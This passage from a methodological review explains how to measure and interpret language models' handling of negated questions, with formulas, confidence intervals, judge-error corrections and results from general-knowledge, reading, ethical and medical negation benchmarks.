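The chance level for pair accuracy is the product of the two questions' chance levels. *TRIAD* (2026), a benchmark of ambiguous questions, applies the same rule to larger groups, using each question's actual number of options. By this rule, a guesser would get all eight of Zhou and colleagues' statements right for about 0.4% of facts. They report average accuracy as points above its chance level of 50%, so "+20" means 70%.

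### Estimating how often a model ignores the negation

A reader who has only the two accuracies, without the four counts, can still estimate how often a model ignored the negation. Suppose the model answers a share *a* of the original yes/no questions correctly and ignores the negation in a share *s* of the variants, independently of whether it knows the answer. When it takes the negation into account, it reverses its original answer and is right if the original answer was right. When it ignores the negation, it repeats its original answer and is right only if that answer was wrong. Its accuracy on the negated variants is therefore

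*n* = *a*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *a*)*s* = *a* − *s*(2*a* − 1)

which gives

*s* = (*a* − *n*) / (2*a* − 1).

With *a* = 0.90 and *n* = 0.60, *s* is 0.30 / 0.80 = 0.375. This is more than the 30-point drop in accuracy, because ignoring a negation sometimes turns a wrong answer into a right one. It is close to the result from the full counts, where the model repeated its answer in 34 + 4 = 38 of the 100 pairs. Counting the repetitions directly is better when the individual answers are available.

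If the model always ignores the negation, *s* is 1 and *n* is 1 − *a*. A model that gets 90% of the originals right scores 10% on the variants, far below the chance level of 50%. A better-informed model that gets 98% of the originals right scores only 2%. Zhang and colleagues use an equivalent equation to explain why scores on NeQA, their two-option test, can fall as models improve. One model from the company Cohere scored 8% on a sample of 100 NeQA questions.

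The estimate assumes that the model knows the fact equally well in both wordings, reverses its answer whenever it notices the negation, and has no preference for yes or no. It also assumes independence, which is doubtful because Yoon and colleagues found that models repeated an answer more often when they were more confident in it.

Unless we assume independence, the two accuracies give only a range for the number of pairs in which the model repeated its answer. The model in the example got 10 originals wrong, so it got only the variant right in at most 10 pairs. It got only the original right in 30 more pairs than that, because the number of correct answers fell from 90 to 60. The model therefore repeated its answer in at least 30 pairs (30 + 0) and at most 50 (40 + 10).

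The estimate also becomes unreliable when *a* is near 0.5, because the formula divides by a number close to zero. With *a* = 0.55, *s* is 0.5 if *n* is 0.50, but 1 if *n* is 0.45 and 0 if *n* is 0.55. At *a* = 0.90, a change of 0.05 in *n* changes *s* by only about 0.06. When *a* is exactly 0.5, *n* is also 0.5 however often the model ignores the negation, so the accuracies contain no information about *s*.

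The formula applies only to questions with two possible answers. With four options and an answer key that accepts any option that is wrong for the original question, a model that notices the negation can be right without knowing the fact. If it picks at random among the three options it believes are wrong, accuracies of 90% on the original questions and 60% on the negated ones imply that it ignored about 42% of the negations.

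### Models that answer by a fixed rule

A set of yes/no questions is balanced if yes is the correct answer to half the originals and no to the other half. On such a set, three models that know nothing can all score 50% on the originals and 50% on the variants:

| Model | Accuracy on each half | Answer-change rate | Pair accuracy | Consistency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guesses at random | 50% | 50% | 25% | 50% |
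| Always says yes | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Says no if the question contains "not", otherwise yes | 50% | 100% | 50% | 100% |

The correct answers in each pair are opposites, so a model that always says yes gets exactly one of the two right and has a pair accuracy of 0%. This reveals a bias that its accuracy on the original or negated questions alone does not show. Similarly, *FriendBench* (2026), which tests whether models can tell how well two people know each other, found that accuracy near chance could hide strongly one-sided answers.

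The third model gets a perfect answer-change rate and perfect consistency without knowing any facts. Its pair accuracy is 50%, twice the chance level, so that score on a balanced set is not evidence of knowledge. In the running example, the 90% accuracy on the originals is the evidence that the model isn't following such a rule.

On an unbalanced set, fixed rules can score much higher. If yes is correct for 90 of 100 originals, always saying yes scores 90% on the originals and 10% on the variants, the same as a well-informed model that ignores every negation. The formula for *s* gives 1 in both cases. Saying no whenever "not" appears, and yes otherwise, scores 90% on both halves and 90% on pairs. Testers should therefore report accuracy separately for questions where the correct answer is yes and questions where it is no, since a model that always says yes scores 0% on the second group.

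### Testing only questions that the model first got right

A wrong answer to an open question can be a correct answer to its negated version. Testing only questions whose original version the model answered correctly removes such cases and makes a repeated answer easier to interpret, but it also introduces three problems.

The questions a model originally answered correctly include lucky guesses. Suppose a model knows the answers to 80 of 100 yes/no questions and guesses the other 20, getting 10 right. The tester keeps the 90 questions it answered correctly. If the model guesses again on the negated versions of the 10 lucky ones, it repeats its original answer on about 5. It therefore changes its answer on about 85 of the 90 questions, or 94%, even though it handled negation correctly in every question whose answer it knew. If a model knows only 20 answers and guesses the other 80, the tester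 keeps 60 questions, 40 of them lucky guesses, and the rate falls to 67%.

The second problem is regression to the mean. Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so they can answer the same question differently on different runs. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, and the tester keeps only the 80 it gets right on the first run. Its first-run score on those 80 is 100% by construction, but if the tester asks them again unchanged, the model gets about 64 right, or 80%. Someone who compares its score on the negated versions with the original 100% would wrongly attribute this 20-point drop to the negation.

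This effect can be large. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) reports a retest in which Claude Opus 5 judged the same 18 flawed items twice. It correctly rejected 9 the first time and 8 the second, but gave the same verdict on only 11, so it must have rejected only 5 of the original 9 again. If the researchers had kept only those 9, its score would have dropped from 100% to 56% even though the items were the same.

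The remedy is to select questions using one run, then ask the selected originals again alongside their negated variants and use the new answers to the originals as the baseline. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), a study of medical triage advice, illustrates why the baseline must cover the same cases. Its researchers kept only cases where rewording had not changed the doctors' majority verdict. The doctors seemed to do better after the rewording when compared with a baseline from all the cases, but this gain disappeared when the researchers recalculated the baseline using only the cases they had kept.

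Third, the answer-change rate covers only the originals that a model answered correctly, so each model is scored on a different set of questions. The models that Yoon and colleagues tested answered between 32 and 54% of the originals correctly, and their sets probably differ in difficulty. It is fairer to compare two models only on the originals that both answered correctly. Pair accuracy avoids this selection because it uses the full set.

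### Changed answers that are still wrong

With open questions, the answer-change rate can be high even when the new answers are poor. Yoon and colleagues show this by training Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model, to handle negation better. The table gives results for PopQA, a set of questions about well-known and obscure facts.

| Training method | Answers that changed | Changed answers of the right kind |
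| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 58.1% | 99.7% |
| Direct preference optimisation | 100% | 42.8% |
| Unlikelihood training | 99.95% | 54.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 96.8% | 100% |

Direct preference optimisation trains a model to prefer one answer over another, while unlikelihood training makes an unwanted answer less probable. After either kind of training, the model almost always dropped its original answer when the question was negated, but about half of its new answers were of the wrong type. The model trained by supervised fine-tuning, which learns from example answers, has excellent scores in the table, but about 92% of its replies to each kind of question were a single stock answer.

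A stock answer can pass both checks in the table even if the model has not worked out what to exclude. It fails when it is also the correct answer to the original question. In those cases, supervised fine-tuning reduced the answer-change rate from 34.2% to 18.8%. Neither check tests whether the new answer is true, so a fuller score for open questions would also require the new answer to match the answer key.

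### How much uncertainty remains with 100 pairs

A 95% confidence interval is a range computed by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated experiments. The simplest method adds and subtracts 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*) from the observed proportion *p*. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this approach for language-model tests, which often have thousands of questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, advise against it for small tests. In their simulated tests with 100 questions, these "95%" intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The formula also gives an interval of zero width when a model gets everything right, even though 100 correct answers don't prove that its true accuracy is 100%.

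Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which pulls the estimate slightly towards 50% and is available in standard software. For a perfect score on 100 questions, the Wilson interval runs from 96% to 100%. For the running example it gives these ranges:

| Score | Observed | 95% Wilson interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy on originals | 90/100 | 83–94% |
| Accuracy on negated variants | 60/100 | 50–69% |
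| Answer-change rate | 56/90 | 52–72% |
| Pair accuracy | 56/100 | 46–65% |

To check whether the negation lowered accuracy, a tester needs a method for paired data. McNemar's test uses only the pairs in which the model got one question right and the other wrong. As *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) explains, the other pairs carry no information about a difference between the two accuracies. If negation made no difference to accuracy, the 38 mixed pairs should split about evenly. They split 34 to 4. The exact version of the test treats each mixed pair as a coin toss, and a split at least this uneven would occur about six times in ten million. The common approximation is

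χ² = (|*O* − *V*| − 1)² / (*O* + *V*) = (30 − 1)² / 38 = 22.1

which is far above 3.84, the usual threshold for significance at the 5% level.

Smaller effects are much harder to detect. If the mixed pairs split 10 to 4, accuracy drops by six points, but chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven 18% of the time.

The drop should also be reported with a confidence interval. Its approximate standard error is √(*O* + *V* − (*O* − *V*)²/*N*) / *N*, or 5.4 points in the example, so the 30-point drop has a 95% interval of roughly 19 to 41 points. Pairing usually makes the interval narrower, because the same questions tend to be easy or hard in both conditions. With negated questions, pairing can make it wider, because a model that ignores every negation is right on the variant exactly when it was wrong on the original, so the two results move in opposite directions. The paired interval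 is still the correct one, even when it is wider.

McNemar's test can miss failures when errors on the originals and the variants balance out. On a balanced set of 100 pairs, a model that always says yes gets only the original right in 50 pairs and only the variant right in the other 50. Its accuracy is the same on both, so the test shows no problem. *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a milder case, in which changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right were both common and nearly cancelled out. Publishing all four counts (both right, only the original right, only the variant right, both wrong) lets readers see this.

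These calculations also assume that the pairs are independent. Four negated wordings of one question are not independent, because a model that lacks the fact may fail on all of them. Miller found that allowing for related questions tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage. One solution is to estimate the uncertainty by repeatedly drawing whole questions at random, each with all its versions, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does for paraphrases. A tester who compares many models or wordings should also correct for the number of comparisons, since some will look significant by chance. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing test results, does both.

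### Asking each question several times

Repeated runs reduce the uncertainty that comes from randomness in a model's answers, but not the uncertainty that comes from having only 100 questions. In an example from Miller, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Asking each question twice cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and asking four times cuts it by half. No number of repetitions can cut it by more than two thirds. The tester should average the runs for each question first and then compute the standard error across questions, because five runs of 100 pairs still give a sample of only 100 pairs.

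Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words, also makes answers steadier. Miller advises against this unless the low temperature is itself being studied. At temperature zero, a model that would otherwise give the right answer 55% of the time may always give it, and one that would give it 45% of the time may never do so. This removes the randomness between runs but increases the differences between questions. When the answer is a single word and the model's probabilities are available, Miller recommends using the probability of the correct answer as the score.

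When each question is run several times, pair accuracy can be defined as the chance that a randomly chosen run of the original and one of its variant are both right. If a model gets the original right in 80% of runs and the variant in 50%, that chance is 40%. A stricter definition counts a pair only if every run of both questions is right. With five runs of each question, a model that is right 95% of the time would then pass only about 60% of pairs. Either definition is reasonable, but the tester should choose one before seeing the results. The two questions should also go to the model in separate conversations, as in Yoon and colleagues' test, so that its first answer can't affect its second.

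### Grading free-text answers

Even yes/no answers can be hard to grade when a model writes a sentence. Asked "Is it true that amoxicillin cannot treat strep throat?", it might reply "Yes, amoxicillin can treat strep throat." A program that reads only the first word would mark this wrong, even though the rest of the sentence is medically correct. The safest course is to require a single word from a fixed pair, such as "true" or "false", and to record contradictory replies separately. The tester must also decide how to count refusals. In *FriendBench*, one audio model answered only 45% of the items, so its accuracy on those items covered less than half the test.

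For longer answers, testers often use a second language model as a judge. Cocchieri and colleagues have one model match each free-text answer to one of the original exam options. This model agreed with human annotators on 95.5% of 300 answers. When no option clearly matches, a stronger model judges whether the answer is still correct. A medical expert reviewed 200 of these harder decisions and found about 81% fully correct and 7% partly acceptable, so the judging was less reliable for these answers.

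A judge's errors can distort the comparison between original and negated questions. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, consider a judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones. If a model's true accuracy is 90% on the originals and 60% on the variants, this judge reports 84% and 66%. The 30-point drop shrinks to 18 points. The correction is

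true accuracy = (reported accuracy − share of wrong answers accepted) / (share of right answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted).

For the variants, this gives (0.66 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.60. The two acceptance rates have to come from a sample of answers that people have also graded, which adds uncertainty. Like the formula for *s*, the correction becomes unstable when the denominator is close to zero, which here means that the judge accepts right and wrong answers at nearly the same rate. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, notes that halving the denominator roughly doubles the margin of error.

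The acceptance rates may also differ between sets of answers. When Fiedler used Mistral Large to grade biology answers, the gap between the two rates was 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 12B. Original and negated questions could differ in the same way, particularly if the judge itself sometimes overlooks a "not". People should therefore check a sample of answers from each half, and the tester should correct each half's score using the rates from its own sample.

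## Results on general-knowledge and reading questions

In 2022 and 2023, language models often scored below chance on negated questions, and larger models sometimes scored lower than smaller ones. In the most detailed test of 2026, models still repeated their original answer after the question was negated in 37 to 71% of cases. Models that work through a question in writing before answering have generally done better, so scores depend partly on whether a test allows this.

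### Asking for the wrong answer (2022)

The models tested in the 2022 and 2023 studies are long out of date, but the pattern in their scores is still worth knowing because a weak model can show it today.

Jang and colleagues negated the instruction and left the question unchanged. They took 300 items from each of nine datasets covering commonsense reasoning, completing short texts and general knowledge. A model chose from fixed options twice for each item, once with an instruction such as "Complete the sentence with the appropriate ending" and once with an instruction that asked for "an inappropriate ending".

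The tests covered GPT-3, OpenAI's main model at the time, in four sizes from 350 million to 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Larger versions generally scored higher under the original instruction and lower under the negated one. Researchers call this decline with size inverse scaling. OPT, an open family of models from Meta, showed the same trend.

The average of the two scores stayed near 50% at every model size, which could result from either picking the same option both times or guessing. The answer key counts every option except the original answer as correct for the negated instruction, so a model that picks the same option both times is right exactly once per item and averages 50% however much it knows. A model that guesses also averages 50%, because its chance levels on the two versions add up to 100%. Only the separate scores distinguish the two cases.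 The larger models did better on the originals, so they evidently knew more of the answers and gave them under both instructions.

Jang and colleagues tried several remedies. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, did slightly better but still got worse as model size increased. Solved examples in the prompt clearly helped only the largest GPT-3, and only on the general-knowledge questions. Extra training on negated instructions raised the scores for those instructions but lowered the scores for the original ones, so the average stayed near 50%. This would happen if the models had learned to prefer wrong answers without becoming more sensitive to the instruction.

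Three 13-year-olds answered 100 items from each of three of the datasets, half with the original instruction and half with the negated one. Their average score was 31.3 points higher than the best method's. The sample is small, but their success suggests that the negated instructions were clear enough to follow. Jang and colleagues guess that large models treat a rare negative word as a grammatical error and ignore it, but they did not test this.

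### When larger models did worse, and when they recovered (2023)

Zhang and colleagues showed that changing the prompt could reverse the trend. They tested four model families from OpenAI, Cohere and AI21 Labs on 100 questions from NeQA, their set of negated questions with two options, using three kinds of prompt.

| Prompt | What it adds to the question | Result as models grow |
| --- | --- | --- |
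| Plain | Nothing | Scores fall in three of the four families |
| Hint | A note to choose the wrong answer to the original question if there is a negation | GPT-3's scores fall, then rise |
| Worked examples | Solved questions with written reasoning | Scores rise in all four families |

The effect of model size also depended on the model family. With the plain prompt, GPT-3's scores fell as model size increased, while scores for a later GPT-3 series with extra training on many tasks fell and then rose.

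In the worked examples, the reasoning first answers the question without its negation and then picks the other option. Every NeQA question contains a negation, so a model that always picked the other option would do well without checking for one. Larger models may have succeeded this way, so their results show that they could follow the two steps but are weaker evidence that they understood "not".

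Zhang and colleagues divided the task into two skills to explain the three trends. They measured question answering by accuracy on the original questions, and negation understanding by asking the models whether pairs of sentences such as "Child wants love" and "Child does not want love" were the same or different. In the GPT-3 models, question answering improved steadily with size, while negation understanding stayed low up to a certain size and then rose steeply.

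Below that size, a model gives the same answer to the original and the negated question, so each new fact it learns adds a point to its score on the originals and takes one off its score on the negated variants. Above that size, new facts raise both scores. The table shows these effects for four hypothetical models, calculated with the earlier formula for a model that ignores some negations.

| Model size | Accuracy on originals | Negated: every model ignores "not" | Negated: larger models begin to notice it | Negated: every model notices it |
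| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small | 60% | 40% | 40% | 60% |
| Medium | 70% | 30% | 30% | 70% |
| Large | 80% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| Very large | 90% | 10% | 90% | 90% |

In the fourth column, the large model ignores half the negations and the very large one ignores none. The scores in that column fall and then rise as models get larger, which is the U-shaped trend. The third column shows inverse scaling, and in the last column scores improve with size, as they ordinarily do.

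Anyone who compares two models on negated questions also needs their scores on the original questions, because a score that falls as models get larger doesn't mean that the larger models understand negation less well.

The evidence for this account has two weaknesses. Zhang and colleagues drew their 100 questions from 944 for which larger models clearly did better on the original version. This makes the pattern easier to see, but the results can't show how common it is among questions in general. They also report that negation understanding appeared in smaller models with a stronger prompt. But that prompt began by stating that negated sentences differ from the originals, which gives away the answer to the same-or-different question.

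Hasan and colleagues report that two broader studies from 2023 also found widespread failures. Truong and colleagues, in *Language Models Are Not Naysayers*, tested GPT-Neo, GPT-3 and InstructGPT on six negation benchmarks. The models often missed negations, misjudged the meaning of negative words and failed to reason from negated statements. Larger models did no better, and sometimes did worse, unless they had been trained to follow instructions. Jang and colleagues had found that even InstructGPT models did worse as they got larger, so the benefit of instruction training may depend on the task.

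In *This Is Not a Dataset*, García-Ferrero and colleagues used about 400,000 sentences and concluded that models relied on superficial cues. Further training improved the results but did not fully solve the problem.

### Negation inside a reading passage (2022)

The tests by Jang and Zhang put the negation in the instruction or the question. *CONDAQA* (Ravichander, Gardner and Marasović, 2022) put it in a passage the model had to read and kept the question the same. Paid workers chose Wikipedia passages that contained a negation and rewrote each one in three ways.

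| Edit | What changes | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Paraphrase | The wording, but not the meaning | An "uncommon" form of tetanus becomes a "rare" one |
| Scope | What the negation applies to | A ban on selling and transporting alcohol becomes a ban on selling it |
| Affirmative | The passage now affirms what it had denied | An "uncommon" form would become a "common" one |

The workers then wrote questions about what the negated statement implies. One passage says that British politician Benjamin Disraeli's family was "of no great distinction", and that he disliked his middle-class birth. The question is whether a biography about his middle-class upbringing would have flattered him, and the answer is no. Scope edits changed the correct answer for 71% of the questions, and affirmative edits changed it for 78%.

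CondaQA has 14,182 question-answer pairs, with more than 200 negative expressions, including "lest" and "in the absence of". The main score besides accuracy is consistency, the share of questions that a model answers correctly for all four versions of the passage. The last three columns below show consistency across only the original passage and one edited version.

| | Accuracy | All four versions | Original and paraphrase | Original and scope edit | Original and affirmative edit |
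| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always the most common answer | 47.8% | 1.4% | 51.5% | 16.5% | 8.7% |
| InstructGPT with solved examples | 60.9% | 20.3% | 63.9% | 36.4% | 34.0% |
| InstructGPT with examples and written reasoning | 66.3% | 27.3% | 64.3% | 45.1% | 44.9% |
| UnifiedQA-v2 3B, trained on CondaQA | 73.3% | 42.2% | 72.8% | 55.7% | 57.2% |
| People | 91.9% | 81.6% | 93.7% | 86.5% | 88.2% |

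Written reasoning barely changed InstructGPT's score on paraphrases, where the answer should stay the same. It added about 9 points on scope edits and 11 on affirmative edits, where the answer usually changes. So it helped mainly when the model had to take the altered statement into account.

The best model was UnifiedQA-v2, a 3-billion-parameter model built for answering questions. When it answered correctly for the original passage, it was also right for 91% of the scope edits that left the answer unchanged, but for only 63% of those that changed it. In a sample of 1,080 pairs where removing the negation changed the correct answer, the model changed its answer in 44%. Ravichander and colleagues take this as a sign that models are somewhat sensitive to negation, in contrast to the earlier findings on BERT.

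Ravichander and colleagues trained a model on the questions alone to check whether they could be answered without the passages. It got 52% right, barely more than it would have by always giving the most common answer, and its consistency was 12%. The high scores therefore depended on reading the passages.

The researchers' selection of questions somewhat inflates the human scores. Five people answered each test question, and the researchers generally kept a question only if at least four of them agreed, so human accuracy on those questions could not fall below 80%. The exceptions were questions with the answer "don't know", some of which the researchers checked themselves. The selection explains part of the gap between people and models, but it can't explain the model's trouble with edits that change the answer.

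### Open questions with current models (2026)

Yoon and colleagues give the most detailed picture of current models. They negated questions from six existing benchmarks:

- PopQA asks for facts, such as the capital of a country.
- RippleEdits supplied facts for unfinished statements, such as "The occupation of Enrico Chiesa is".
- PhantomWiki asks about invented people in computer-generated worlds, for example who somebody's father-in-law is.
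- SynthWorlds asks questions that take several steps, such as who influenced the field in which a person works.
- GQA and PTR ask about pictures, for example what colour a shirt is.

For each question, the researchers created up to four negated variants, using "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means". After quality checks, 105,048 pairs remained, and they kept half for the final test. The table gives each model's answer-change rate.

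| Model | PopQA | RippleEdits | PhantomWiki | SynthWorlds | GQA | PTR | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.2% | 44.8% | 70.1% | 42.9% | 77.5% | 72.5% | 62.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 66.3% | 51.0% | 67.0% | 34.9% | 73.7% | 68.6% | 60.3% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 55.4% | 52.5% | 63.3% | 24.5% | 55.2% | 66.2% | 52.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 55.3% | 43.6% | 39.1% | 31.6% | 61.4% | 57.1% | 48.0% |
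| Gemma 3 12B | 58.1% | 31.1% | 50.4% | 42.3% | 58.3% | 44.4% | 47.4% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 56.2% | 32.0% | 65.3% | 30.5% | – | – | 46.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 40.8% | 14.1% | 66.4% | 35.0% | 46.3% | 31.8% | 39.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.3% | 13.5% | 26.8% | 32.2% | – | – | 28.9% |

When a model did change its answer, the new one was the right kind of thing, such as another city, in 87 to 98% of cases, depending on the model. The main failure was repeating the original answer, such as answering "Madrid" to "What is not the capital of Spain?"

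Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, changed its answer slightly more often than the two commercial models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. The averages are not fully comparable, because OLMo and Llama can't process pictures and were tested only on the four text sources. On those four, Claude Sonnet 5 averages 55% and GPT-5.6 Luna 42%, below the much smaller OLMo. However, Luna answered more of the original questions correctly than OLMo did, so the two models' rates are based on different sets of questions.

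The three Gemma models improved with size, from 39% to 47% to 63%, the opposite of the trend in 2022. But these are only three sizes from one family, and on PhantomWiki the middle one did worst. The SynthWorlds column is the least certain because that source supplied only 840 pairs, about half of them for the test.

The people in PhantomWiki are invented. A model can't know from its training data who Vita Herrera's father-in-law is, and has to find the answer in the text supplied with the question. GPT-5.6 Luna still repeated its answer in 61% of these cases, so the failure isn't limited to famous facts that a model may have seen thousands of times.

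#### Confidence and favourite answers

Models repeated an answer more often when they had been more confident in it, as measured by the average log-probability they gave to the words of the original answer. Yoon and colleagues found this relation across the six open models taken together, but its strength and shape differed between models.

The arithmetic that explains inverse scaling on NeQA doesn't fully explain this result. Yoon and colleagues count only the original questions that the model answered correctly, so extra knowledge alone can't produce it. Among those correct answers, the model changed the more confident ones less often when the question was negated. A tester who keeps only the questions that a model answers most reliably may therefore find a lower answer-change rate than one who keeps every question it answers correctly.

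Models also favoured certain answers to negated questions. Suppose a model tends to say "Paris" when asked which city is not a certain country's capital. That answer is right for Spain but wrong for France. Yoon and colleagues found that in 42 of 44 combinations of model and source, the answer-change rate was lower when the favoured answer matched the original answer. For Gemma 3 12B, it was 34% when the two matched and 53% when they differed. A model can therefore pass many items by giving a habitual answer, largely without working out what the question excludes.

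#### Could the models reason first?

Yoon and colleagues don't say whether the models could reason before answering. They print the prompts for their judge model but not the prompt for the tested models, and they give no reasoning settings for GPT-5.6 Luna or Claude Sonnet 5. In their analysis of the open models, they assume that the answer starts directly after the question, so those models probably answered without reasoning first.

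This is a serious gap because written reasoning helped so much on NeQA and CondaQA. The rates of 48% and 60% for the two commercial models may be much lower than the same models would reach with reasoning turned on, so it is safest to treat them as results for one unspecified setting.

#### What counts as a good answer to an odd question

Yoon and colleagues deliberately kept questions that few people would ask, such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" They told the judge that checked the questions to assess grammar but ignore naturalness, and not to reject a question for having many valid answers.

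The researchers didn't ask people to answer the negated questions, so we don't know how often people would also say "Madrid". Someone reading "What is not the capital of Spain?" quickly could take "not" for a misspelling of "now", which differs by one letter and makes a normal question. A model that made the same correction would seem to have ignored the negation.

This explanation is less plausible for "by no means", which is hard to type by accident. The main results combine all four kinds of negation, so they don't show whether models did better with that wording. A tester can reduce doubt about whether the negation is intended by giving the question a purpose, for example "Name a city that is not the capital of Spain."

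### Agreeing and disagreeing with ethical proposals (2026)

Some questions have no agreed answer, but a model should still answer them consistently. Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, tested this with 14 ethical dilemmas. In one, a repairman can't afford surgery for his daughter and knows a store that would be easy to rob. The models had to agree or disagree with a proposal, which came in four versions:

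- He should rob the store.
- He should not rob the store.
- He should save his daughter even if it means he must rob the store.
- He should not save his daughter if it means he must rob the store.

Elkins and Chun gave each version to 16 models 30 times. They counted a response as endorsing the action if the model agreed with a positive version or disagreed with a negative one. A model with a stable view should have about the same endorsement rate for every version. The table gives the rates across all the dilemmas.

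| Version | Eight US commercial models | Four Chinese models | Four small open models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Should do it | 25% | 37% | 24% |
| Should not do it | 34% | 21% | 77% |
| Should pursue the goal even if it means doing it | 32% | 39% | 31% |
| Should not pursue the goal if it means doing it | 57% | 44% | 100% |

The Negation Sensitivity Index is a model's highest endorsement rate minus its lowest. It runs from 0, for a model unaffected by the wording, to 1, for one that reverses completely. Scores ranged from 0.18 for GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash to 0.86 for Phi-4-mini and Llama 3.2 1B. Larger and more expensive models did not always score lower. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.71, higher than one of the small open models. With only 14 dilemmas, the uncertainty is large. The 95% interval for GPT-5.1 runs from 0.03 to 0.36, so small differences in rank mean little.

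Despite its name, the index covers more than negation. The two longer versions also mention a goal and a condition, and Elkins and Chun warn that negation alone can't explain the differences these versions produce. The comparison between the first two rows of the table best isolates negation.

#### A habit of disagreeing

Even in those rows, the 77% for small open models is easy to misread. These models agreed with "should" 24% of the time and with "should not" 23% of the time, so they disagreed with about three quarters of proposals of either kind. Either ignoring "not" or a habit of disagreeing would produce equal rates like these. A model that always disagreed would have an endorsement rate of 0% for "should" and 100% for "should not", and an index of 1, even if its answers reflected no view about robbery.

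The word "disagree" can also be ambiguous. Two trained people read 198 of the responses, including the models' reasons. Of the 102 responses that the scoring rule had counted as endorsing the action, 39 did not endorse it, and 25 of those included reasons against it. When a model answers "disagree" to "He should not rob the store" and then explains why robbery is wrong, "disagree" may refer to the robbery rather than the statement. "Yes" is similarly ambiguous as an answer to "Isn't the heart size abnormal?"

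This makes the most dramatic figures doubtful. In the robbery dilemma, the US models' endorsement rate rose from 40% for "should" to 98% for "should not". Taken literally, the second figure would mean that commercial chatbots almost always recommended robbery when given a proposal not to commit it. Elkins and Chun treat such rates as upper limits on real endorsement.

Disagreeing with both versions can also be consistent. Someone who thinks an action is allowed but not required can reject both "should" and "should not", because the two are contraries. This matters little here because the human readers found only one such view in the 198 responses.

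GPT-4o mini could not replace the human readers. It matched their labels for 81% of the responses, but it never used the labels for uncertainty or refusal. It labeled nearly every response as support or opposition, so it missed the responses that fit worst into a choice between "agree" and "disagree".

#### The effect of deliberation

The models had to state their decision before their reasons, so most of the results reflect immediate answers, except those from models that reason before replying. Grok 4.1's index was 0.47 without such reasoning and 0.20 with it, a reduction of 57%. The intervals for the two versions overlap, and the versions may differ in other ways.

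*Syntactic Framing Fragility* (Elkins and Chun, 2026) reports a companion audit of 23 models. The audit uses the same 14 dilemmas and many of the same models, so it is not independent confirmation. The index averaged 0.52 overall, 0.81 for small open models, and 0.36 for both the US and the Chinese commercial models. Reasoning again helped Grok 4.1, whose index fell from 0.48 to 0.23. The gain was smaller elsewhere; for example, Kimi K2 scored 0.39 in its ordinary version and 0.32 in its reasoning one. In some dilemmas, reasoning made a model less consistent.

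According to the companion audit's main text, the models think through the ethics before deciding, but the prompt template in the appendix puts the decision first. With that order, an ordinary model can't benefit from the reasons it writes afterwards.

The two audits also gave different results for individual models. Gemini 3 Flash scored a perfect 0.00 in the companion audit and 0.18 in the other. The index is the difference between two extremes, so random variation in the answers tends to push it up. Correcting for this lowered Gemini's 0.18 to 0.07. Reducing the randomness of the answers did not make the models more consistent in either audit, so random variation can't explain the large scores.

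### The strongest models of late 2026

A limited search found no results from negated-question tests on the strongest models of late 2026. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 are the most recent commercial models in the studies described here, and neither is its maker's strongest model.

The closest evidence comes from a different kind of test. *Not What You Meant* (Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues, 2026) examines whether models can follow a stated rule for interpreting "not". In formal logic, one such rule treats a statement as false if it can't be established, much as a traveller normally concludes that there is no train at nine if the timetable doesn't list one. Another rule leaves the statement open, much as a doctor should not conclude that a patient has no allergies just because the notes don't mention any.

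Bao and colleagues generated logic problems and told the models which of four such interpretations to use. Two frontier models got every problem in the main set right. The best open model scored between 59 and 74%, depending on the interpretation. All the open models were also sensitive to rule order in more than half of the cases where it made no logical difference.

The perfect scores show that some leading models can handle negation accurately when the problem spells out what it means. A negated question about Spain or amoxicillin doesn't explain the negation, and the model also has to reject a familiar answer. The logic test therefore can't show whether the same models would stop answering "Madrid" to the negated question about Spain.

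## Results on written medical questions

Older and smaller models had a lot of trouble with negated medical questions, and several scored close to chance on short medical statements containing "not". Stronger models lost much less accuracy. One test found a 60% failure rate on inverted exam questions, but that figure depends heavily on how the researchers scored the answers. The newest model in these tests is GPT-5-mini, released in August 2025, so the results don't cover the strongest models of late 2026.

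### Eight statements from one medical fact

Zhou and colleagues use a method called PretexEval to turn one entry in a medical database into eight true/false statements. The table shows their symptom templates filled in with influenza and fever.

| Form | Affirmative (label: true) | Negated (label: false) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | Fever is a common symptom of influenza. | Fever is not a common symptom of influenza. |
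| Reversed | Common symptoms of influenza include fever. | Common symptoms of influenza do not include fever. |
| Applied to a patient | If a patient has influenza, they are very likely to have symptoms of fever. | Patients with influenza are unlikely to have symptoms of fever. |
| Reversed and applied to a patient | If a patient has symptoms of fever, they are very likely to have influenza. | Patients with symptoms of fever are unlikely to have influenza. |

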